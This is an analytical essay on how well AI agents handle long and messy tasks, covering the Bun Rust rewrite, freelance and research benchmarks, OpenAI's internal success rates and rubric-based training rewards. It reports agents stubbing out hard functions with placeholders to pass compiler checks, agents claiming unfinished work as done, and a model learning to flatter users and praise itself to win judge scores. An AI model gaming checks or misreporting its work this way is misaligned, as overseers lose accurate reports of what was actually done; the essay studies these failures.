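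None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner's software divided them among 64 agents. Once the program ran, the agents worked through the failing tests in the same way. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

The agents didn't work independently, since Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, they overwrote each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. This removed the compiler errors but left the functions unimplemented, and Sumner had to tell the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. A check that is quick to run can therefore lead agents away from the goal if they find an easier way to pass it.

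The new version passed every test but still had new bugs. Sumner lists 19, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the agents copied a line that checks a result and also updates the list of files to reload. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that users get, so reloading worked in developers' copies but broke for some users.

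Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* to relying on the tests at all, because the same tests had failed to catch the many bugs that Sumner gave as the reason for the rewrite. This is a good argument against treating a full pass as proof of quality. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the new program does what the old one did, since the tests only had to detect differences between the two. The 19 new bugs show that the tests still missed some differences.

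Evidence that the Rust version of Bun works also comes from use outside the tests. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on it since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found the version number of the new, then unreleased Bun in an installed copy of Claude Code.

Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours, but this project does not establish a 6,000-hour time horizon. It is only one case, a person was in charge, and the public rarely hears about similar projects that failed.

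### Are these really long tasks?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post questioned whether these tasks are long in the relevant sense, since many of them split into small pieces that people with little knowledge of the whole project could do. For example, to rewrite a program that has tests, one person can pick a failing test, run the original program to see the correct behaviour, write the missing code and check that nothing else broke, and another person can continue from there.

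The commenter therefore proposed a different measure. Suppose an unlimited number of people could work on a project, but each had to leave for good after a fixed number of hours. The measure is the fewest hours per person that would still let the project succeed. For Greenblatt's examples, the commenter thought this might be a few days or a week, even if one person working alone would need months or a year.

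By the same argument, a huge team working this way would make many mistakes in anything the tests don't cover, and its code would be hard to maintain. The commenter thought AI rewrites had roughly these problems. A similar issue arises with METR's usual definition of a time horizon, which METR (2026) describes as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace, meaning work in which each step has to wait for the one before. If 6,000 hours of work consist mostly of short jobs that people could do side by side, the serial part is much shorter.

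Greenblatt largely accepted the point, agreeing that the horizon could well be only a few days by the new measure. The reply had three main parts:

- The original estimates didn't assume unlimited computing. They assumed that the AI could cost between 1% and 100% as much as a person doing the task, depending on the task.
- A short horizon on the new measure could have large practical effects. An AI that matched a team of people who each stayed for a week might speed up AI research a great deal, even if an ordinary one-week horizon would not.
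- AI agents may become better than people at working in relays. They already absorb written notes about a complicated project very quickly, so handing work over costs them less.

The commenter agreed that splitting up these tasks might not slow the work down much, but still disagreed with Greenblatt about why agents do so well on them. Greenblatt emphasises that the work is easy to check, both in training and during the run. The commenter thought agents succeed at the very longest tasks mainly because those tasks are easy to divide, and so didn't expect equally impressive results on work that is hard to delegate.

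The two explanations overlap, because tests help make work divisible. Each failing test is a small job with a clear end, and the rest of the suite catches changes that break other workers' code. The Bun rewrite fits the commenter's description well. In it, 64 agents worked at once, each on a small share of the errors, and Sumner's guide supplied what they all needed to know.

The MirrorCode results are harder to explain by task division alone, because Epoch AI used a single agent that had to design the whole program. But even that agent's work was partly divided. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software condensed the earlier part, and the model continued from there. To separate the effects of easy checking and task division, researchers would need tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide, such as a program built around one difficult algorithm.

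### Mathematics and new ideas

Mathematical proofs are easy to check but can be very hard to divide into smaller tasks. They also test whether agents need tasks with "little new ideation" to succeed. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, so the final criterion is exact. The feedback along the way is much poorer, because the program can check whether an agent has proved an intermediate result, but not whether that result will help prove the theorem.

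Open problems are the clearest test of this because nobody has published a solution. If agents can succeed only with ideas already on the internet, they should fail at any problem that needs a new one, however exact the final check is. Fixing one failure after another would also help them less than it does with software, because a rejected proof shows which step failed but not whether the whole approach was wrong.

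Even a success wouldn't show that agents have good judgment about ideas. A developer could run thousands of agents on one problem and let most of them follow bad ideas, because the proof checker will reject any proof that doesn't work. In Greenblatt's AI research trial, by contrast, each idea took time and compute to test, and the agents spent much of their time waiting for results. A formal proof also starts from a precisely stated theorem, so an agent doesn't have to decide which question is worth answering.

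## How often do agents succeed at real professional and research work?

The best agent now produces acceptable work on about 41% of a set of real freelance projects. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete, without help, 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks its staff give them. Most of this work has no equivalent of a proof checker, so people, or models standing in for them, have to judge it. These rates have risen quickly, but we can learn little from them about why agents still fail, because none of the comparisons holds task length, required skill and subject fixed.

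### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid for, collected from freelancers in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29.

Each project consists of a written brief, the client's input files and the freelancer's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files and must produce its own version. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept that version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no credit for partly finished work. The evaluators are human because no program can reliably tell whether, for example, an animation looks professional or a floor plan follows the client's sketch.

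In October 2025 the best agent passed on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, which would be about 99 projects. It also reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Agents can therefore do a good deal of work that only a person can grade, but they do much worse on these projects than the projects' length would suggest. METR's latest measurements indicate that GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a work week. With that horizon and the slope from the earlier worked example, METR's curve predicts success on about 75% of projects of the median length and 57% of projects of the average length. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 21%, so its excess success rate is roughly −36 to −54 percentage points.

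Unclear criteria could explain some of that shortfall, but so could other factors. Many of the projects are visual, and agents have long been weak at visual work even when the goal is definite. Matching a professional's finished product is also harder than passing a set of tests. In the original study, agents sometimes handed in corrupted files, left out parts of the job or made videos far shorter than the client wanted. These failures had nothing to do with taste, and the agents could have noticed them by checking their files against the brief.

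Human judging alone doesn't make scores low. In GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, professionals from 44 occupations compared models' work with that of their peers, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human version in just under half of cases. A month later, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. GDPval's tasks were shorter than the Index's, at about seven hours on average, and many required documents, slides or spreadsheets, which language models handle much better than video or 3D design.

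How strict evaluators are probably matters more now than in 2025. When nearly every project failed badly, lenient and strict evaluators would have given almost the same score. An agent that passes two projects in five is likely to have many more borderline cases.

### Partial credit

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored models more leniently. They assigned tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

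The 65% score is the share of grading criteria the models met, not the share of tasks they finished. A research plan that meets seven of ten criteria earns 70%, but nobody can use it if one of the missing three is a workable budget. The 65% therefore can't be compared with the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where work that falls short in one important way scores zero.

AI did much worse in Epoch AI's first attempt, in February, when researcher Anson Ho tried to give it some of his own tasks and it failed all of them. The later set of tasks is larger and scored differently, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

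### Short answers and rubrics in science

FrontierScience, a benchmark of questions in physics, chemistry and biology, comes closer to a direct comparison between clear and unclear criteria. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes its two halves:

| | Olympiad half | Research half |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 60 |
| Writers | Former medalists and coaches from international science olympiads | Scientists with or studying for a PhD |
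| Answer | A number, an expression or a short piece of text | A long written analysis |
| Grading | Right or wrong | A rubric worth 10 points, with 7 needed to pass |
| GPT-5.2's score, December 2025 | 77% | 25% |

GPT-5 graded both halves, because having experts read every response would have taken too long.

One chemistry question from the Olympiad half asks for the structures of five compounds, given clues about how they react with each other. A question from the research half asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel compound affects its electronic structure, its reactivity and several other properties. The rubric for the research question gives up to a point for each of several items, such as explaining why older methods of making such compounds offer little control over their structure. A response that mentions this limitation without explaining it properly can earn half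 a point.

The 52-point gap is too large to be an accident of which questions OpenAI picked. Treating each half as a random sample of similar questions gives a 95% interval of about 38 to 66 points. But the halves differ in much more than how clear their criteria are. The research questions have more steps and require more specialised knowledge, and nobody has published how long people take to answer either kind. When OpenAI reviewed the failures, it found mistakes in reasoning and calculation, wrong facts and poor understanding of niche concepts, all of which can also occur on questions with clear answers.

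The pass mark can also make a moderate difference look huge. Suppose a rubric has ten independent one-point items. A model that gets each item right 75% of the time will reach seven points on 78% of the questions, while one that gets each item right 54% of the time will do so on only 25%. Real rubric items aren't independent, since one early mistake can lose several points, but GPT-5.2 may well have earned about half the available points on the research questions.

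The writers also threw out some questions because OpenAI's internal models had answered them correctly. If they did this more often in one half than in the other, that would have changed the gap.

Being able to check an answer may still affect how well models do here. The chemistry question about the five compounds gives the molar masses of several of them, so a model can calculate the mass of each structure it proposes and discard those that don't match. The question about the nickel compound offers no similar check, and the model can't see the rubric. OpenAI could test whether this matters by asking for one short, checkable conclusion from each research question, leaving the science unchanged.

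These scores are a year old, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the gap in December 2025 is a poor guide to how current models would score. The benchmark also leaves out much of what scientists do. OpenAI notes that it doesn't test whether models can come up with new hypotheses or work with real experiments.

### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

Every task in these benchmarks was chosen by someone who wanted to test AI. AI companies can also look at what happens when their own researchers use agents for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gave a first set of results, and a second report with the same main title followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main success rates from the November report:

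| Tasks | Period in 2026 | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

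Inference and serving code is the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

These rates seem surprisingly low at first. If we take the middle of each range as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's curve through the two October figures, we get a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's figure of about a work week is 18 times as long.

Much of that difference could come from whose time OpenAI is estimating. If the estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, 2.2 hours of that person's work might take an outsider between 11 and 40 hours, based on the five- to 18-fold difference METR found on its own code. If they describe a newcomer, the two measurements do disagree, and agents are much worse at everyday research than at METR's tasks.

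OpenAI's measure is also strict in that it doesn't count tasks that succeed after a researcher corrects the agent. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats the 25% success rate for serving code as a 75% failure rate, but some of that 75% probably succeeded with help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was true in March, when 13% of such tasks succeeded without help, then more than 26% succeeded in total. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

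The same distinction helps make sense of OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition even if it usually fails at such tasks when working alone.

### How OpenAI decided what counted as success

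For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to examine session records and judge how each task turned out. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Such a classifier can make mistakes that don't cancel out. Agents often report that they have finished when they haven't, and a classifier might sometimes count this unfinished work as a success. If it counted one failure in five as a success and never counted a success as a failure, a true success rate of 33% would appear as 46%.

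The September report also left out every session whose outcome was uncertain, and counted only tasks for which the classifier could find what OpenAI calls a "ground truth outcome". This rule is sensible for measuring success at tasks with clear results, but it is most likely to remove tasks with unclear ones, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how agents do on them. Running a program shows whether an agent has fixed a crash, but when a researcher asks an agent which of three directions looks most promising, the session may contain nothing that shows whether the advice was good.

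Suppose researchers delegate 60 tasks with clear criteria and 40 with unclear ones, and agents succeed at 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. The true success rate is 44%. If the classifier can determine the outcome of 55 of the clear tasks but only 10 of the unclear ones, the measured rate will be about 35 successes in 65 tasks, or 54%.

The bias could also go the other way. A researcher who gets a good result may use it and close the session, leaving the classifier no evidence to judge by, whereas failures often produce complaints and error messages. If we know how many sessions are missing, we can calculate how far they could move the rate. With 30% of sessions missing and a measured rate of 46%, the true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if every missing session failed, to 62%, if every one succeeded.

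EconoTimes reports that OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison. Neither its account nor The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions how the new method handles uncertain outcomes, so it is unclear whether the 46% also excludes them. Until OpenAI publishes the share of sessions it left out and success rates by task clarity, its figures are best read as success rates on research tasks with a recognisable result.

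### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI cautions that the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

The September report shows that the agents' work changed between January and August. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which ranges from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. In January, most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

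Monitoring is also the work agents did best, so a shift toward monitoring could raise their overall success rate even if they did not improve at any task. If their success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 20% on all others, while monitoring grew from 5% to 25% of the two- to four-hour tasks, their overall rate would rise from 23% to 35%. That is about half of the increase OpenAI measured. Monitoring's shares of the tasks are invented here because OpenAI measured growth in the amount of text agents produced, not in the number of tasks.

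Other changes in delegation would have made the agents' progress look smaller. OpenAI found that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length removes much of the effect of longer tasks, but a higher-level task may be harder than a routine one of the same length. If researchers were giving agents harder work in October than in March, the agents improved by more than 23 points. To separate agent improvement from changes in delegation, OpenAI could run its October agents on a fixed sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

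Researchers also have little reason to delegate only tasks that will probably succeed. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Someone running four agents can tolerate two failures if they are quick to spot. A 46% success rate is therefore more useful for work that is easy to check than for work where finding the mistake takes as long as doing the job.

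The 46% covers only the work that researchers hand over, so it doesn't mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output in August, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to The Rundown AI, staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

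Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, with tasks weighted by how long they take people. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI points out that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure is also closer to the share of research that agents do than to a success rate like OpenAI's, since an agent could lead a quarter of the work and still fail at many of the tasks it tried.

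### Does checkability explain the order?

Agents completed only 25% of serving code tasks without help, compared with 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Serving code is easy to check, because a programmer can run it, compare its output with that of an older version and measure how fast it responds. The low success rate therefore suggests that easy checking is not the main thing that makes agents succeed.

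Part of the explanation may be that the tests for serving code are less helpful than they look. The code often has to run on many machines, and some faults appear only under heavy use. A realistic test can tie up expensive hardware, so an agent can't run it hundreds of times, as agents did with the tests in the Bun rewrite. Greenblatt also expects easy checking to help less with programs that run on many machines. Company engineers may also step in sooner when the code will serve real users, and each intervention counts against the agent here.

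Monitoring may be easier for reasons that have little to do with feedback. An agent watching a training run mostly has to read numbers and logs and recognise familiar signs of trouble, without changing anything. People spend much of their time on such tasks waiting, so three hours of monitoring may involve far less thinking than three hours of programming. The success rate also depends on how often something goes wrong. If 75% of runs have no problems, an agent that always reports no problems will be right 75% of the time. A better test would count the problems an agent caught, the problems it missed, and its false alarms.

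The two types of task might also differ in length. Because of these differences, the 79% and 25% figures neither support nor refute the idea that agents depend on good feedback. They do show that being testable in principle isn't enough. Success seems to depend on whether the agent can run a good test easily and often, and whether it can use the result to decide what to do next.

An experiment on AI research supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could discover a new technique for training models. They compared the agents' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published method that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' models had never seen the paper describing that method. The agents had a definite target, since they could train a model with their own technique and measure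 how much it improved. Their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human authors' improvement. If the published method raised a model's score from 40 to 60, for example, the agents would have raised it to 43. They fell far short even though they had an exact measure of success, which fits Greenblatt's condition that a task should need few new ideas as well as being easy to check.

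The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, though, because Owen and Bye chose a technique that had already worked, and many human researchers must have tried ideas in the same period that led nowhere. A typical research team given the same budget and told to find an equally good method might also have failed. The result so far also rests on a single technique. The agents' feedback was exact but slow and expensive, since they had to train a model to test each idea. A fairer test of whether ideas or feedback held them back would give some agents a much larger budget for experiments and others a short hint about the method, then see which group came closer to the human result.

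## Are agents improving more slowly on messy tasks?

Nobody has shown that agents are improving more slowly on messy tasks. In METR's own task suite, they improved about as much on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. Progress looked slower when people judged the work, but that estimate comes from only five models and changes a lot depending on which models and projects researchers include. The rate of improvement matters because it determines whether agents' performance on messy work trails their performance on tidy work by a fixed delay or a growing one.

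### Level and rate

Suppose an agent's time horizon on messy tasks is k times shorter than on tidy ones, and both horizons double every D months. Messy work then reaches any given horizon later by:

delay = D · log₂ k

A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings. That is a delay of about two years at the 218-day doubling time Kwa and colleagues use to illustrate this kind of calculation, and about one year at METR's latest doubling time, which is roughly 3.6 months according to Faisal.

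The table shows how long agents would take to reach longer horizons if horizons on tidy tasks double every 3.6 months. It starts with a horizon of ten hours on tidy tasks and one hour on messy tasks.

| Horizon | Tidy tasks | Messy tasks, same doubling time | Messy tasks, doubling time twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Now | 12 months | 24 months |
| 100 hours | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
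| 1,000 hours | 24 months | 36 months | 72 months |

In the third column, messy work stays a year behind, while in the last column the delay grows from two years to four. With the 218-day doubling time, every wait in the table would be about twice as long.

Kwa and colleagues also find that forecasts depend more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month (167 hours). At 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

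METR's messiness penalty is fairly small when expressed as a delay. Three extra messy features lower success by about 24 percentage points, which for a task at the agent's horizon has the same effect as dividing the horizon by 3.4. That is 1.8 doublings, or a little over six months of progress at the latest doubling rate.

These delays depend on the doubling time, and METR's estimate of it varies with the starting year. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a tenfold gap would mean a delay of about 21, 14 or 10 months.

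The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian found that going from three to 30 minutes is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a tenfold gap between short horizons might close much sooner than the formula predicts.

### Similar gains in METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues divided their tasks by messiness score and compared the trends. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and less messy groups. They found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had plateaued or was much slower.

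This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it covers only a narrow range of messiness. Few short tasks in the suite have high messiness scores, so even the messier group must have been fairly tidy. A program also graded every task, so the result provides little evidence about how quickly agents are improving at work that only a person can grade.

Equal gains in percentage points can also correspond to different growth in horizons. Suppose success rose from 40% to 80% on the tidier tasks and from 10% to 50% on the messier ones. With the slope from the earlier worked example, the horizon would have grown eightfold on the tidier tasks and 13-fold on the messier ones, so messy work would have been catching up.

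METR reports similar exponential growth in several domains with very different time horizons, which gives some indirect support for the idea that agents improve at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 40- to 100-fold gap between software tasks and operating a computer by sight amounts to a delay of 19 to 24 months. But those computer tasks are tidy, so they are weak evidence about messiness. Agents are improving at some work that people grade, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

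Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people can change the measured trend, which makes rates of improvement hard to compare between sets of tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the benchmark's time estimates account for part of the difference. When they timed people on four tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, the average was 33 minutes.

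Underestimating how long easy tasks take makes weaker models look worse than they are, since those are the tasks they can do. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. The improvement from Claude 3 Opus to o1 was therefore sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

A similar bias could affect any comparison of messy and tidy work. ErnestScribbler found that most errors in the human times would not change METR's doubling time much, but couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the times on those tasks would be too short, and the growth in horizons would look slower than it was.

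### Slower progress with maintainers as judges

In METR's maintainer study, maintainers accepted agents' work about 24 percentage points less often than it passed tests. METR estimates that the acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +20 points a year.

The estimate changes a great deal with the choice of data:

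| Data | How much more slowly maintainer acceptance rose, in points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, without adjusting for rejected human code | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best at their release | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The negative figure means maintainer acceptance rose faster than test passing on scikit-learn. The trend on pytest was in the same direction as on Sphinx.

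Restricting the sample to the best models removes only GPT-5. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, about as many as Claude Opus 4 (60), but maintainers judged its code to be much worse. Because GPT-5 was one of the two newest models in the study, its poor reviews lowered the end of the maintainer trend. The slower progress may therefore be due more to one company's model than to agents in general.

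METR calls the result only weak evidence. Its standard errors don't include uncertainty about which models happened to be in the sample.

If we take the main estimate literally, the adjusted and unadjusted differences together imply that test passing rose by about 28 percentage points a year and maintainer acceptance by about 18 after the adjustment. Maintainer acceptance averaged 33%, against 58% for the tests, and a one-point gain represents more progress at the lower rate. If we allow for that and assume that success falls equally steeply with task length on both measures, the doubling time for mergeable code would be about 1.4 times as long as for test-passing code.

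METR's time horizon estimates from the same reviews are less reliable but suggest a larger difference. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon doubled 3.6 times when measured by tests and twice when measured by maintainer review.

### OpenAI's internal success rates

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that AI performance is improving faster on benchmarks than on real work. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon for the same model was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

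The estimated 80% horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes. Naam also calculates that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted.

The choice of an 80% success rate could matter a lot here. We can see this by fitting METR's curve to the success rates that OpenAI reported for March and October on two- to four-hour and four- to eight-hour tasks:

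| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the 80% horizon barely changed. In relative terms, agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, which kept the 80% horizon low.

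This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. But it shows that the same results can support both the claim that agents are improving almost as fast as they are on the benchmarks and the claim that they are hardly improving.

Greenblatt thinks horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, but wrote in spring 2026 that this gap didn't seem to be growing rapidly. Naam's ratios are much larger, which may be partly because Naam used a stricter success rate and, for the newest models, extrapolated horizons.

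### Partial credit on a debate experiment

A pass-or-fail score can also hide years of progress. In August 2026, a researcher in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, tested this by having 12 models reproduce the same experiment. The models ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, and each had three attempts.

The experiment came from the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. One player argues for the right digit in an image and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels to persuade the judge, a small neural network that sees only six pixels. The players choose their pixels with Monte Carlo tree search rather than a trained model. The search simulates many possible continuations of the game and favours the moves that tend to win.

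To reproduce it, a model had to write code to train the judge on sparse pixels and code to play the game. The researcher drew up 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

| Models | Typical result |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Started on the digit classifier but soon produced nonsense |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined the classifier correctly, but didn't train it on sparse pixels, had the players move at random or made other conceptual errors |
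| GPT-4 | Got neither the judge nor the game right |
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | Often left placeholders for the hardest parts, or got the tree search wrong |
| o1 | Built a real tree search and debate in one of three attempts |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Looked mostly correct but had subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Reproduced most or all of the experiment in most attempts, and in all three by GPT-5.6 |

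One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign on the lying player's turns. The liar should try to lower the honest player's chance of winning. Without the minus sign, both players worked toward the same result, so there was no debate.

Almost no attempt before GPT-5 produced a complete reproduction, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Counting only complete reproductions would have shown no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

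Such a jump can result from simple probability. If a model meets each of 14 independent requirements 70% of the time, it meets all of them in less than 1% of attempts. At 90% per requirement, it succeeds in 23% of attempts, and at 99% it succeeds in 87%. Going from 70% to 90% per requirement therefore adds about 22 points to the overall success rate, while going from 90% to 99% adds about 64.

METR's tests of whether models can design new AI evaluations may be an example of the same thing. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-written designs useful, so a count of useful designs would have shown no improvement. But on a finer scale, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

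The debate experiment covers only one task, with one person's list of requirements and three attempts per model. A different list could have given a different curve, since some requirements are much easier than others. The original paper was also public, so later models may have seen more discussion of it, or code for it, in training.

Reproducing a published experiment isn't especially messy. The paper describes what to build, a knowledgeable reader can check whether the code does it, and the model doesn't have to decide whether the experiment is worth running. The results show that partial progress can come long before useful output, but not that models are making such progress in research judgment. Partial scores can also rise without leading to complete success if the last few requirements depend on an ability that models aren't acquiring.

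The researcher also argued that a task may look impossible to grade today because models are still bad at it. In 2023, models' attempts at this task were so far from correct that a grader could hardly have told better from worse, and the task would have seemed a poor fit for reinforcement learning. Once models could write partial versions, a grader could easily rank them using the same list of requirements.

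### Taste and judgment

Progress may be slower on messy work that requires "taste" and "judgment", by which Greenblatt means making good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, such as which design will be easiest to extend or which experiment is worth the money. Greenblatt thinks AI models are quite bad at this in many fields and are improving at it substantially more slowly than at general agent work.

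The proposed explanation is that models acquire taste from pretraining, in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning in a particular field. The taste they get from reinforcement learning doesn't carry over well to other fields. Where developers can't easily do reinforcement learning, taste would therefore improve only as fast as pretraining does, which Greenblatt guesses is two or three times slower than AI progress overall.

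If horizons on such work doubled every 7 to 11 months instead of every 3.6, a tenfold increase would take two to three years instead of one. But these are personal estimates, and Greenblatt also thought pretraining might improve unusually fast in 2026, which would weaken the prediction.

Agents have particular trouble with expensive experiments. Greenblatt found Claude Opus 4.5 too reluctant to use computing resources and Opus 4.6 too willing. Training a model to judge how much to use would be expensive, because each practice attempt would need as much computing power as a real project, though training on smaller projects might carry over to larger ones. At the rate of progress in early 2026, Greenblatt expected models to need at least several more years to match the best human experts at using expensive resources.

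### Rubrics and model judges as training reward

The main reply is that developers can do reinforcement learning without tests. They can write a rubric, like those in FrontierScience, and have another language model judge whether each attempt meets its criteria. The attempt's reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

reward = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the attempt as meeting it and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts that score above the average for the same task more likely.

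Suppose four attempts at the debate experiment meet 6, 6, 8 and 10 of the 14 requirements. A pass-or-fail grader gives all four a zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With the rubric, the third and fourth attempts score above the average of 7.5, so training makes the model more likely to write code like those attempts.

Early experiments suggest this can work for written answers. In July 2025, researchers at the data company Scale AI published a method called Rubrics as Rewards, which they tested on medical and scientific questions. A model judge scored each answer against a rubric written for that question. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, their best version did up to about 30% better in relative terms than a method in which the judge gave each answer a single overall rating.

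HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model judge, so some of that gain could come from learning what such judges score highly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with definite answers, the gain was about 7%.

In August 2025, a team at Ant Group reported training a model on about 5,000 examples with rubrics for qualities such as writing style, which raised its average score on open-ended benchmarks by about five points. But the model also learned to get higher scores from the judge by complimenting the user's question at the start and praising its own answer at the end, so the team had to add a rubric that penalised this. Strict rules about following instructions also reduced creativity when the team trained on both at once, so it trained on them in stages.

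Both experiments trained models to write single answers rather than to work for hours with tools. In long agent tasks, a judge has more to check and the model has more opportunities to fool it. Suppose one attempt at the debate experiment meets eight of fourteen requirements and says what is missing. Another meets four and fills the other ten with convincing placeholders. If the judge accepts half of the placeholders, the second attempt scores nine, and training will favour it even though most of its work is faked.

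Developers can reduce this problem by having the judge run the code instead of only reading it, or by having people check a sample of its decisions. A rubric that leaves out what matters is harder to fix. The researcher who wrote the 14 requirements already knew what a correct debate experiment looked like. But even expert reviewers often can't tell how valuable a new research direction will be, and it may take years to find out. A proposal can earn points on a rubric for a clear hypothesis and a sensible control group and still be a waste of time.

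## What happened when agents were given alignment research?

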